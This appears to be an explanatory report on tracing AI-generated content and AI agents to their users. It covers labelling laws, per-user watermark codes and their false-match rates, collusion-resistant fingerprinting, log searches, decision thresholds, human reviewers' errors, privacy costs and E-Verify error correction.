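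California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure naming the company and the system, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free detection tool. An amendment passed in October 2025 moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and show users what they find. Where technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly strip that data, which addresses the losses that Indicator and The Washington Post observed.

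China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public, and to put the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. Platforms must check that metadata and label an item as AI-generated if the metadata shows it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform has only detected signs of it. The last category lets a platform act on a style detector's guess without presenting it as fact. The measures also prohibit people from maliciously removing or forging labels.

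The EU's code comes closest to regulating accuracy. It requires "low error rates" on a variety of samples, including content that the company's system did not make, but sets no numerical limit. Until officials recognise common benchmarks, companies test their detectors by their own methods, and regulators can ask to see the documentation. A company that wrongly flags one human text in 1,000 and a company that wrongly flags one in a million could therefore both describe their error rates as low.

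## Can content be traced to the user who generated it?

Most of the watermarks described so far identify a company's AI system, not the customer who used it. To trace content to a customer, the company can give every user a different mark. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, made an early systematic study of this approach. In its simplest form it works like this:

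1. When a user signs up, the company assigns them a code, a random string of n bits (0s and 1s).
2. Whenever the user generates something, the company's software hides the code in it.
3. If the content later turns up somewhere, the company's decoder reads n bits from it.
4. The software compares these bits with every user's code and picks the code that agrees in the most places.
5. If at least t places agree, the company names that user. Otherwise it names nobody.

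A successful match links the content directly to an account, without finding the session first. But step 4 involves searching many records for one that fits, so false matches become more likely as the company gains users.

### How often an innocent user matches by chance

The decoder returns n bits from any picture, including a photograph that nobody marked. Because the codes are random, each of those bits has an even chance of agreeing with a given user's code, like a coin flip. The chance that at least t of the n bits agree is

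q = [C(n, t) + C(n, t + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of n. As in the register searches described earlier, the expected number of chance matches among N users is N × q. The chance that anyone at all matches cannot be higher than that.

Suppose a company has 100 million users, gives each a 32-bit code and requires 29 agreements. Then

q = (4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1) / 2^32 ≈ 1.28 in a million,

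so about 128 users match any unmarked picture by chance. The company would name an innocent person almost every time. With 64 bits and 58 agreements, the required share of agreeing bits is the same, about 91%, but q falls to about 4.5 in a trillion. The chance that anyone matches is then only about 0.05%.

Shorter codes can be enough for a small service. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 users and a 48-bit code, where at least 44 bits must agree to count as a match. This keeps the chance of a false match below one in a million. With 100 million users, the same code and threshold would give a chance of more than 7%.

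Even a 0.05% false match rate is too high for routine scanning. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would get about 45,000 false matches, each linking a picture to a particular person. Requiring 62 agreements out of 64 would reduce this to about one a day.

Measured error rates fit the formula well. In *CLaW*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched a register of a million 48-bit codes for matches to 6,000 unmarked pictures. When a match required at least 44 of the 48 bits to agree, 0.05% of the pictures matched a code in the register. When it required 45, 0.01% did. The formula gives 0.076% and 0.007%.

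Some of a real decoder's bits come out as 1 more often than others, unlike fair coin flips. Random codes still keep the average number of false matches at N × q, but a user whose code resembles the decoder's usual output could match unmarked pictures repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues calculated a worst case for 100 million users and 64 bits, in which every bit agrees with every user's code 55% of the time instead of 50%. The chance of a false match is then up to 6%, over 100 times the coin-flip figure.

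### When damaged bits point to the wrong user

Compressing or cropping a marked picture can change some of the bits that the decoder reads, which usually causes a miss. The table shows how often a 64-bit code falls below the threshold if errors affect each bit independently.

| Bits read correctly | Missed with 58 agreements required | Missed with 62 required |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | under 0.001% | 2.7% |
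| 95% | 4% | 63% |
| 90% | 46% | 96% |

The strict threshold that made daily scanning tolerable would therefore miss most pictures with even moderate damage.

Damage can also make the software name the wrong user if the bits end up closer to someone else's code. This happens only when there are errors in more than half of the places where the two codes differ, so codes that differ in more places are harder to confuse.

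Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of assigning 64-bit codes to 100,000 users. With random codes, the two most similar codes differed in only 8 bits, so errors in five of those bits could cause one user to be mistaken for the other. They then chose each new code to be as different as they could manage from the existing ones, which took 24 milliseconds per user. The two most similar codes now differed in 17 bits. If a match requires 58 bits to agree, it would take at least 11 errors to identify the wrong user, and seven to ten errors would produce no match.

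Keeping users' codes far apart gets harder as more users join. Among 100 million random 64-bit codes, a typical code would differ from its nearest neighbour in about ten bits, and the closest pair would probably differ in only two or three. Longer codes can be spaced further apart, but they help only if the image can hold the extra bits reliably. In the 2024 tests, accuracy fell slightly when the researchers increased the length from 64 to 80 bits, because their watermark could not do this.

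### Results for pictures

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on small images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. With 100,000 users, at least 94% of unedited images were traced to the right user, even for the user with the worst results. Accuracy dropped sharply under heavy JPEG compression, which also visibly damaged the images.

Newer methods withstand more editing. CLaW, the method of Song and colleagues, adds the code during the last steps of image generation and strengthens it if a test reading is too weak. The table compares how often CLaW and an older method, RivaGAN, identified the right user of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 after edits including compression, cropping, blurring and changes in brightness.

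| Registered users | CLaW, unedited | CLaW, edited | RivaGAN, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 98.6% | 92.3% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 97.9% | 90.0% |
| 1 million | 99.8% | 96.5% | 85.7% |

In the developers' own tests, the decoder read only 84% of the bits correctly, or about 40 out of 48, from phone photographs of marked pictures on a screen. That is below the threshold of 44, so a typical photograph of this kind would not be matched to any user.

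Tracing is less developed for pictures that a user uploads for an AI system to edit. *TRACEMARK* (2026) describes a method for these pictures, with registers of up to 500 users.

A deliberate attack can damage the mark much more than ordinary editing. According to Jiang and colleagues, an attacker with access to the decoder can remove the code while keeping the picture looking good, but one who can only submit pictures and see the results has to degrade them noticeably to do so.

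An attacker might also forge an attribution by copying another user's mark onto a new picture. Jiang and colleagues tried one such attack on three recent watermarks, using 1,000 unmarked pictures, and it never succeeded. Earlier research found that it worked against several watermarks that add the same pattern to every picture. However, a scammer may not need to forge anything, because they can use a marked picture they find online. The code will then correctly identify the person who generated the picture, who may have had nothing to do with the scam.

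### Why text is harder

A short text has far fewer places to hide a code than a picture does. Giving each of 100 million users a distinct code takes at least 27 bits, since 2^27 is about 134 million, and protecting the code against errors takes additional bits.

In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) hide one bit in each token. A secret key and the previous token divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, and the software strongly favours the half that matches the next bit. The software first expands each user's 24-bit code into a longer string, so that different users' strings differ in many places. In the 127-bit version, any two strings differ in at least 35 places, so the decoder can correct up to 17 wrong bits.

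On a base model, one without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, this method recovered the whole 24-bit code from 200 tokens (about 150 words) 99.8% of the time. That training makes the next word more predictable, which leaves less room for the mark. From 127 tokens, the version most resistant to editing recovered the code in only 62% of texts from one chatbot model and 76% from another. Both figures are for a setting in which up to 1% of unmarked texts could falsely match a user. On a platform that checks 100 million human-written texts a day, that would mean up to a million false matches daily.

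Favouring half the vocabulary so strongly changes what the model writes. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the code in the random draw that selects each token, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. It recovered a full 36-bit code from 200 tokens 91.7% of the time.

Editing is the main weakness. When Janas and colleagues inserted random words amounting to 10% of a 200-token text, they still recovered a 20-bit code almost 60% of the time. But Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) got much worse results. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* tested seven methods with 32-bit codes, set to have little effect on the writing. When 10% of the words were deleted or replaced with synonyms, no method recovered a whole code, and the best read only 71% of the bits correctly. After a language model paraphrased the text, all seven read close to 50% of the bits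 correctly, no better than guessing.

The difference probably comes mostly from the strength of the mark. Janas and colleagues used a strong one, while Gloaguen and colleagues kept theirs weak to protect the quality of the text. A company that cares about its model's writing will be closer to Gloaguen's case.

Gloaguen and colleagues also point out that earlier studies mostly tested decoders on text already known to carry a mark. Many of these decoders return a random code from unmarked text. If the company has assigned most of the possible codes, that random code will usually belong to a real user. One remedy is to add check bits, which are calculated from the rest of the code. With 20 check bits, a random string passes about one time in a million. But 27 bits for the user and 20 for the check make 47, more than either new method carried in 200 tokens.

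### Users who combine their outputs

Several users can also weaken their marks by mixing their outputs, which researchers call collusion. *AquaLoRA* (2024) reports averaging two image models with different codes into one. The decoder nearly always read the correct bit where the two codes matched, but read 0 or 1 about equally often where they differed.

Two random 64-bit codes agree in about 32 places. If the bits in the other 32 places become random, the result agrees with each colluder's code in about 48 places, well below the threshold of 58. Lowering the threshold to 48 would catch each colluder only about half the time and would also match about 3,900 innocent users out of 100 million.

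Codes designed against collusion are much older than AI-generated content. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a film distributor who sends reviewers copies with different marks in each scene. Reviewers who collude to leak the film can combine scenes from several copies. A *fingerprinting code* lets the distributor identify at least one of them, as long as no more than a set number, c, collude. The distributor can't be sure of identifying them all, because the group could leak one member's copy unchanged.

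Gábor Tardos introduced the best-known family of these codes in 2003. They limit both the chance of accusing an innocent user and the chance of catching nobody. According to *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), the original version needs

100 × c² × ln(N/ε)

bits, where N is the number of users and ε the accepted chance of a false accusation. For 100 million users, ten colluders and a chance of one in 1,000, that is about 253,000 bits.

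Much of this length is needed to keep the chance of missing every member of the group extremely low. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues calculated in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that codes about five times shorter are enough for typical error rates, or about 51,000 bits in this example. The theoretical minimum for large groups replaces the 100 in the formula with about 1.4, giving about 3,500 bits. Even that would take a text of about 15,000 words at PURA's rate of 36 bits per 200 tokens.

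The code's length depends far more on the number of colluders than on the number of users. Going from a million users to 100 million lengthens the code by only about 22%, while doubling the number of colluders quadruples it. That is a problem when accounts are easy to create, because one operator with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook, can act as 88 colluders.

Cohen and colleagues designed a text watermark that provably identifies at least one colluder and no innocent users, except with negligible probability, as long as enough of the model's original text survives. Texts too short to trace to anyone can still be recognised as AI-generated.

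For pictures, Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, assign each user a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space instead of a string of bits. If several users collude by averaging their copies of a picture, they also average their directions, and the result still points partly towards each of them. With K colluders, the similarity to each one's direction is about 1/√K, or 0.32 for ten, while the similarity to an unrelated user's direction stays near zero.

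In a register of a million users, the method identified all ten colluders and nobody else in 98% of tests. With 15 colluders this fell to 52%, and with 20 to under 1%. At the threshold used, about 1% of searches would identify an innocent user, which is much too high for routine scanning. Running the mixed picture through an image generator erased the marks, but it also changed the picture considerably.

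This kind of collusion requires several marked copies of the same picture. Users of an image generator often won't have them, because the same prompt usually gives each user a different picture. Mixing text is easier, since anyone can combine paragraphs generated from several user accounts.

### Searching stored outputs instead

A company can also search its own record of outputs for exact or near copies of the disputed content. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes this for text and tests it on 15 million stored outputs. The paper uses the search to detect AI-generated text, but a match also leads to a user if the company ties each stored output to an account. The company doesn't need to hide codes or other signals in conversations, but it must have stored the output when its model produced it.

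Common phrases are the main source of false matches. Thousands of users may have asked for a polite email declining an invitation, and many will have received almost the same sentences. Suppose a million stored outputs answer the same question as the disputed text, and each has a 50% chance of matching it at each successive word. About one will share the first 20 words by chance, but the chance that any shares the first 40 is about one in a million. In practice, stock phrases tend to recur whole, so even a fairly long match can be a coincidence.

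False matches also increase with the number of stored outputs. If 100 million users each generate ten outputs a day and the company keeps them for 30 days, it holds 30 billion, which is 2,000 times as many as in the 2023 test. A search that produced one false match for every 100 human-written texts checked against the smaller store would produce about 20 for each text checked against the larger one.

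Searching by meaning instead of exact wording helps find reworded texts. But answers to the same question often mean the same thing, so such searches also return more outputs from unrelated users. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a finding that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the accuracy of such searches by 75%. The survey still suggests that searching stored outputs could be the most accurate method where it is feasible, and that parties to a court case might request access to the database.

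To trace a few outputs, the company has to store everyone's, including medical questions and private letters. Anyone allowed to search the store could also check whether a particular text is in it. User codes avoid storing the texts, but whoever holds the decoder and the list of codes could identify the author of an anonymous political post that an AI system helped write.

*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the codes, and advises against relying on a detected mark alone in high-stakes cases. A company could also use a new code for each session and delete the list after 90 days. But with 100 million users each averaging ten sessions a day, it would have 90 billion codes to search. Even if a match required 58 of 64 bits to agree, an unmarked picture would match about 0.4 codes on average, so better privacy would require longer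 codes or a stricter threshold.

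## Which matching designs keep both errors low?

A stricter threshold prevents some wrongful attributions but causes more misses. Somebody has to judge how bad each error is, and then a short calculation gives the threshold.

### When to act on a match

Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful attribution and C2 the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to act against the right party. If a match has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when

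(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If suspending an innocent customer is 20 times as bad as leaving an offender's account open, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Other actions have other costs, so they need other thresholds. The ratios here are only illustrations:

| Action | C1 to C2 | Act if the match is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 to 2 | 33% |
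| Suspension | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Prosecution | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A mistaken warning does so little harm that it makes sense to warn even a customer who is probably not responsible. A company that is 60% sure it has identified the right customer could send a warning at once and look for more evidence before suspending anyone.

The rule works only if p takes the base rate into account. If one of 100 million accounts is responsible, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 20 × 100 million, or 2 billion, to justify a suspension. In the earlier example, agreement on surname and birth date had a ratio of 23 million, which gives a probability of only 19%.

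Another option is to pay for a review. If a review costs r and always finds the truth, it is worth paying for when p is between r/C2 and 1 − r/C1. With C1 at 20, C2 at 1 and r at 0.1, that range is 10% to 99.5%. The range is narrower if reviewers can make mistakes.

### Five designs and one common case

Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, and 10,000 of them offend. Each offending account leaves one trace. Investigators try to match every trace to an account and act on every match without reviewing it. In each design, 100 of the offenders use somebody else's identity, for example through a stolen key or account, another customer's name, or a picture that another user generated.

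The measured inputs for the log searches come from tests by Chocron and colleagues, and those for the watermark come from tests by Song and colleagues. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Design | Measured inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Surname and birth date | None | Both agree for 92.15% of right accounts and for 4 in 100 million others |
| Signed identifier | None | 20% of offenders present one, including the 100 who use someone else's; no accidental matches |
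| Log search | Finds 79% of marked conversations; wrongly matches 0.20% of others | 100,000 sessions in each time window |
| User watermark | Traces 97.3% of marked pictures when 45 of 48 bits must agree and there are a million users | The same share with 100 million users; random codes |
| Log search, then a second check | The search finds 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matches 1.5% of others | 100,000 sessions; the second check passes 95% of right sessions and one in 100,000 wrong ones; independent errors |

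The second check could compare the messages the victim received with what the model wrote in each candidate session. This is a different kind of evidence from the planted signals, which are in the text the agent read.

The weighted error total in the results counts each miss as 1 and each wrongful attribution as 20. An offender who uses someone else's identity usually causes both errors, because the system identifies an innocent party instead of the offender.

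| Design | Wrongful attributions | Misses | Share of matches that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname and birth date | 40,100 | 880 | 19% | 803,000 |
| Signed identifier | 100 | 8,100 | 95.0% | 10,100 |
| Log search | 2 million | 2,200 | 0.4% | 40 million |
| User watermark | 99 | 370 | 99% | 2,300 |
| Log search, then a second check | 240 | 930 | 97% | 5,800 |

Doing nothing would miss all 10,000 offenders, for an error total of 10,000. Only the watermark and the two-stage search do better than that, so only they are worth using as grounds for suspension. Acting on every result of a log search alone would do much more harm than doing nothing, but the search is a good way to produce a list for further checks.

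The signed identifier does slightly worse than doing nothing, even though no signature check fails. So few offenders present their own identifiers that the 100 stolen ones make up 5% of the matches. If half of the offenders presented their own identifiers and the number stolen stayed at 100, 98% of matches would be correct and the total cost would fall to 7,100.

The comparison favors the watermark because it assumes that every trace is a picture from the company's own system and that nobody has attacked the mark. Text is much harder to match to a user. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a text watermark identified the right user among 100,000 for only half of unaltered texts, at a false positive rate of one in a million. With that recovery rate, the watermark row would have about 5,000 misses.

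### Why some designs do better

The number of comparisons explains much of the table. Searching by surname and birth date compares each trace with 100 million accounts, which produces about four accidental matches per trace. If each trace came with a claim to one account, the same two fields would produce 0.0004 accidental matches across all 10,000 traces. Weak evidence can therefore be enough for verification if the claimant is honest. An impostor can look up a birth date, so a secret key is safer.

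When a search is unavoidable, shortening the list of candidates helps. Jiang and colleagues suggest excluding users the company has verified offline as trustworthy, or using network addresses and behaviour to pick out likely suspects. Cutting the list from 100 million accounts to a million would reduce the accidental matches on surname and birth date from 40,000 to 400, and about 95% of matches would be right. But if the shorter list leaves out 5% of the offenders, the search will miss them however good the evidence is.

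Longer codes help when investigators don't know where a picture came from. Suppose they also submit 100,000 pictures that the company's system did not make. With a 48-bit code that requires 45 bits to agree, about 660 of these would match a user by chance, and the share of correct matches would fall from 99% to 93%. A 64-bit code that requires 58 bits to agree would reduce the number of chance matches to about 45, if the pictures can hold the extra bits.

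The threshold matters too, and Song and colleagues' measurements show how to choose one. With a million users, requiring 44 matching bits traced 98.5% of marked pictures and falsely matched 0.05% of unmarked ones. Requiring 45 traced 97.3% and falsely matched 0.01%. Among 10,000 marked pictures, the stricter setting therefore causes 120 more misses. If a wrongful attribution is 20 times as bad as a miss, the extra misses are worth accepting once investigators submit more than 15,000 unmarked pictures, because

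15,000 × 0.04% × 20 = 120.

A platform that scans everything its users post should therefore use the stricter setting, while a court that already knows a picture came from the company could use the looser one.

Combining several items from the same user also reduces misses. Jiang and colleagues matched several pictures from each user separately, then took a majority vote, which raised the average share of correct attributions from 99.8% to 100.0%. This works only when investigators already know that the same user made all the pictures.

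### When two checks make the same mistake

The two-stage search does well because the second check removes almost all of the 1,500 false candidates that the first produces for each trace. Let f be the false match rate of the first check, and r the chance that the second check is wrong about a session when the first is already wrong. The rate at which both are wrong is

f × r.

If the errors are independent, r is the second check's ordinary false match rate, which is one in 100,000 here. The 10,000 traces then produce 150 accidental matches in total.

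But suppose that many scammers buy the same ready-made scripts. Their agents would discuss the same topics, which could trigger the same planted signals, and they would also send the same messages. If one in 1,000 of the first check's false candidates passes the second for this reason, the number of false matches rises from 150 to 15,000. Only 38% of matches would then be right, and the total cost would be about 300,000, far worse than doing nothing. The correlation between the two checks' errors would still be easy to overlook, at only about 0.02, where 1 means they always coincide.

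To find out, a company could measure r directly by planting signals in ten test conversations, which would produce about 15,000 false candidates, and counting how many pass the second check. If errors are independent, even one is unlikely to pass, whereas shared scripts would let about 15 through.

About 90 of the 240 wrongful attributions in the two-stage design fall on owners of stolen accounts. Both checks correctly identify the account, so a third technical check of the same kind would not clear its owner. The company would need evidence about who was using the account, such as a login from an unfamiliar device.

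### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Companies and governments often rely on a person as the second check. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from face recognition, where researchers know the right answers.

Human reviewers catch some false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 people without special training. Each saw 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm would have matched at one of three security settings. Reviewers were less likely to detect false matches at the stricter settings, and their success also depended on which algorithm had made the mistake. The test used the most similar pairs in each range, so reviewers would probably do better on typical pairs.

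The reviewers did not know the algorithm's decisions, so they could not have been deferring to them. The pairs that passed a strict threshold were evidently also the ones that looked most alike to people, which is another case of correlated errors. Raising the threshold leaves fewer false matches, but reviewers are less likely to catch those that remain.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. A reviewer who sees one false match a month may miss an even larger share.

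Reviewers also reject correct answers. Mueller and colleagues showed participants 160 pairs of faces along with an algorithm's answers, all of which were correct. They told participants that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Every participant still rejected at least one correct answer. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw a similarity score were no more accurate overall, but they did not show this bias.

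Experience does not reliably reduce errors. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a face in a list of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. The algorithm could reliably find the right person among more than a million, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, so the staff limited the accuracy of the whole system. Specialist facial examiners do much better, as Mueller and colleagues note, but few offices have them.

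Reviewers seem to defer more to algorithms when the evidence is poor. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, reviewers relied more on the algorithm's decision when faces were masked, but remained just as confident. The same may be true outside face recognition. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

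The cost rule shows how accurate a reviewer has to be. If a reviewer checks every match from the two-stage search and catches half of the 150 accidental ones, the benefit equals preventing 75 × 20 = 1,500 misses. But the reviewer also sees about 9,070 correct matches, and each one they reject adds a miss. The review therefore does more harm than good if they reject more than about one in six of the correct matches, even before counting their wages. An ordinary reviewer could easily do so, since people are often only 70% to 80% accurate at matching unfamiliar faces, according to Mueller and colleagues.

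A reviewer comparing session logs can read whole messages and may do better than someone comparing two photographs, but the face studies do not show whether this is true. They do suggest some precautions. Reviewers could form their own opinion before seeing the machine's answer, and they could look at evidence the machine did not use.

American courts have begun to require such evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). According to the complaint, the police department's policy already treated face matches only as leads. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, also treated candidate matches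 as sufficient grounds for arrest. A written policy does little if nobody checks whether officers looked for corroboration.

### How a register could measure its own errors

All of these calculations require error rates, which register operators cannot learn from daily operations alone. Appeals reveal some false matches, but only when the person affected finds out and objects. They don't reveal missed matches, because offenders who were missed have no reason to appeal.

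Auditors could measure misses by running test agents whose owners the matching staff don't know. If the staff fail to trace 30 out of 1,000, the miss rate is about 3%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. Some of the auditors should try hard to hide who they are, as real offenders would. Auditors can also slip known false matches into the reviewers' queue. This measures how many the reviewers catch and makes false matches less rare, which should keep reviewers more alert.

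The decoy records described earlier can be used to estimate the share of declared matches that are wrong. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* recommends repeating the estimate with fresh decoys and averaging the results, since a single run can be misleading. It also suggests trying several thresholds and choosing one with an acceptable estimated error. For suspensions at 20 to 1, that would mean an average error below about 5%, though individual matches can still fall short of the 95% threshold.

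A random audit of non-matches would seldom find a missed offender, as in the earlier example of 5,000 accounts. It is better to concentrate the audit on accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 50,000 accounts fall in that range and an audit of 5,000 of them finds 30 offenders, the whole range should contain about 300.

That still leaves offenders with low scores. A second source, such as complaints from victims, can help estimate their number. Suppose the system has found 9,000 offenders and complaints independently identify 500, of whom the system had found 400, or 80%. That suggests a total of about 9,000 / 0.8 = 11,250 offenders. This estimate will be too low if victims mostly complain about conspicuous offenders who are also easy for the system to find.

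Registers should also publish their error rates by group. British police use facial recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) reports that, in an independent test, the system returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one setting, searches falsely returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. If 80% of searches concerned white people and 10% each of the other groups, the average would be about 1%, which is 25 times the rate for white subjects and less than a fifth of the rate for Black subjects.

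Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold. The share of searches that produced possible matches then fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Nobody could work out which threshold did less harm without knowing how many true matches the stricter one lost, and the drop doesn't show this because it includes both right and wrong leads.

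Publication would also have helped outside oversight. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, first heard of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, despite regular contact with them, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police say that trained staff check every possible match and look for other evidence. These checks are worth having, but the studies of reviewers give little reason to think they remove the bias.

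For a register of AI agents, the relevant groups would include customers who share cloud addresses, those who buy access through resellers, and people who write in a second language.

### The case against identifying everyone

Even an accurate system would collect information about a very large number of innocent people. In the common case, identifying every account holder means identifying 9,999 innocent people for each offender. If only 1,900 offenders use their own identifiers, the system identifies about 53,000 innocent people for each offender it finds.

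That information can cause harm even without false matches. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who its user is, even if the identifier contains no name. Attackers could steal the database that connects identifiers to users, and governments could force companies to hand it over. Businesses could also follow an identifier from one service to another, much as cookies track people across websites.

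People who expect this may stop using AI systems for sensitive purposes. Someone might avoid asking about an illness or a debt, and a dissident might be afraid to use an agent to publish criticism of a government. The cost rule leaves out this harm because it counts only wrongful attributions and misses. The harm can occur even when every match is right, for example if a government uses a register to find its critics.

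Determined offenders can stay outside the system, and the earlier coverage calculation showed that a register can include nearly all agents and still miss most of the harmful ones. A universal requirement could therefore take away ordinary users' privacy while doing little to stop these offenders.

Chan and colleagues accept much of this and would require identifiers only where an agent can do serious damage, such as in large financial transactions. Suppose that a million of the 100 million accounts make such transactions, and that 5,000 of the offenders need to make them. The requirement would then leave most uses of AI anonymous and identify about 200 innocent people for each offender, instead of 9,999.

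A narrow requirement is also harder to avoid. A bank can refuse a large payment from any agent without an identifier, wherever its model runs. To make the payment, an offender would have to register, steal or borrow an identifier. Chan and colleagues concede that borrowing would be hard to prevent. They also suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, because honest people who run their own agents would need an easy way to get an identifier.

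This answers the objection well for payments but less well for communication. Chan and colleagues also list telephone services and online messaging among the services that could require identifiers. These services carry scams and harassment, but also private conversations and tips to journalists. A rule covering all online messaging would come close to the universal requirement that Chan and colleagues want to avoid. One compromise would be to require identifiers only from agents that contact many strangers, for example more than 100 a day.

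Any narrow rule will also leave some harmful agents without identifiers. The agents on DseWiki did not move money or phone anyone, so a rule limited to those actions would not have covered them. The wiki's moderator would still have needed an AI company to search its logs.

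## What happens to a party who is wrongly matched?

A false match rate counts every error equally, whether someone corrects it within an hour or it ends a person's livelihood. Two AI companies that each wrongly suspend 100 customers in a million could report the same rate, even if one restores every account the same day and the other never answers complaints.

Suppose a company eventually corrects a share s of its wrongful suspensions, a correction takes d days on average, and an uncorrected suspension lasts D days. The average wrongly suspended customer then loses

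s × d + (1 − s) × D

days. If the company corrects 60% of errors after eight days and the rest last a year, the average is about 151 days. Cutting the delay to one day reduces this only to 147, while correcting 90% of errors reduces it to 44. Reaching the customers who never complain can therefore matter much more than answering complaints quickly.

Correction also affects how sure a company needs to be before it acts. Under the earlier rule, a wrongful suspension was 20 times as bad as a miss, so the threshold was 95%. If reliable correction reduced that ratio to four, the threshold would fall to 80%.

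### E-Verify and the workers who never reply

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures on the correction of errors in E-Verify, a federal system that employers use to check whether new employees may work in the country. The employer enters the worker's details, and E-Verify compares them with government records. If the details don't match the records, the employer must tell the worker, who has eight working days to contact the agency concerned. The employer may not dismiss the worker while the case is open. A worker who doesn't contest the mismatch gets a "final nonconfirmation" and usually loses the job.

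When E-Verify flags an authorised worker, it has usually failed to match the worker to a correct record, an error called a false non-match. The effect on the worker is much like that of a wrongful attribution.

Jenks (2025), in *Testimony of Rosemary Jenks*, gives the official counts for the 2024 fiscal year. E-Verify handled about 43.5 million cases and issued an initial mismatch in 1.68% of them, with these outcomes:

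| Outcome | Cases | Share of initial mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Worker cleared | 72,121 | 9.9% |
| Worker contested and lost | 7,323 | 1.0% |
| Worker did not contest | 234,660 | 32.2% |
| Unresolved or still in process | 414,966 | 56.9% |

In the first half of fiscal year 2025, the share of initial mismatches was higher, at about 2.2% of 21.3 million E-Verify cases. E-Verify later cleared the worker in 0.19% of all cases.

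Among the 2024 cases that ended with the worker either cleared or losing a contest, 91% were cleared. People with valid papers have more reason to contest, so this figure can't be taken as the share of all mismatches that were wrong. Even if every worker who lost was unauthorised, that share could be anywhere from 9.9% to 99%, because nobody established the facts in the other cases. The National Immigration Forum's *Error Rates in E-Verify* makes the same point about earlier figures.

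Jenks, who wants E-Verify to be mandatory, says that workers who don't contest a mismatch are generally unauthorised, which is plausible. But if 5% of the uncontested and unresolved cases involved authorised workers, there would be about 32,000 errors in addition to the 72,000 that E-Verify corrected. Similarly, some of the 58 voters in Denton County who missed the deadline to prove their citizenship may be citizens.

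### What independent evaluators found

Westat, a research company working for the government, studied 8.2 million E-Verify cases from the 2009 fiscal year to estimate the errors that went uncorrected. Its *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) estimated that 94% of final nonconfirmations went to unauthorised workers and 6% to authorised ones. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* repeats the 94%, but its counts, 176,000 correct results out of about 191,000, imply 92%. About 11,000 or 15,000 authorised workers received a final nonconfirmation, depending on which percentage is right.

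About 24,000 other authorised workers received a mismatch that year and were then cleared. Counting only successful contests would therefore have missed about a third of the wrongly flagged workers. The American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (2012) cites an earlier Westat estimate that the system wrongly flagged 0.8% of authorised workers, while only 0.3% of authorised workers got a wrong result corrected. By that estimate, counting only successful contests would miss five in eight errors.

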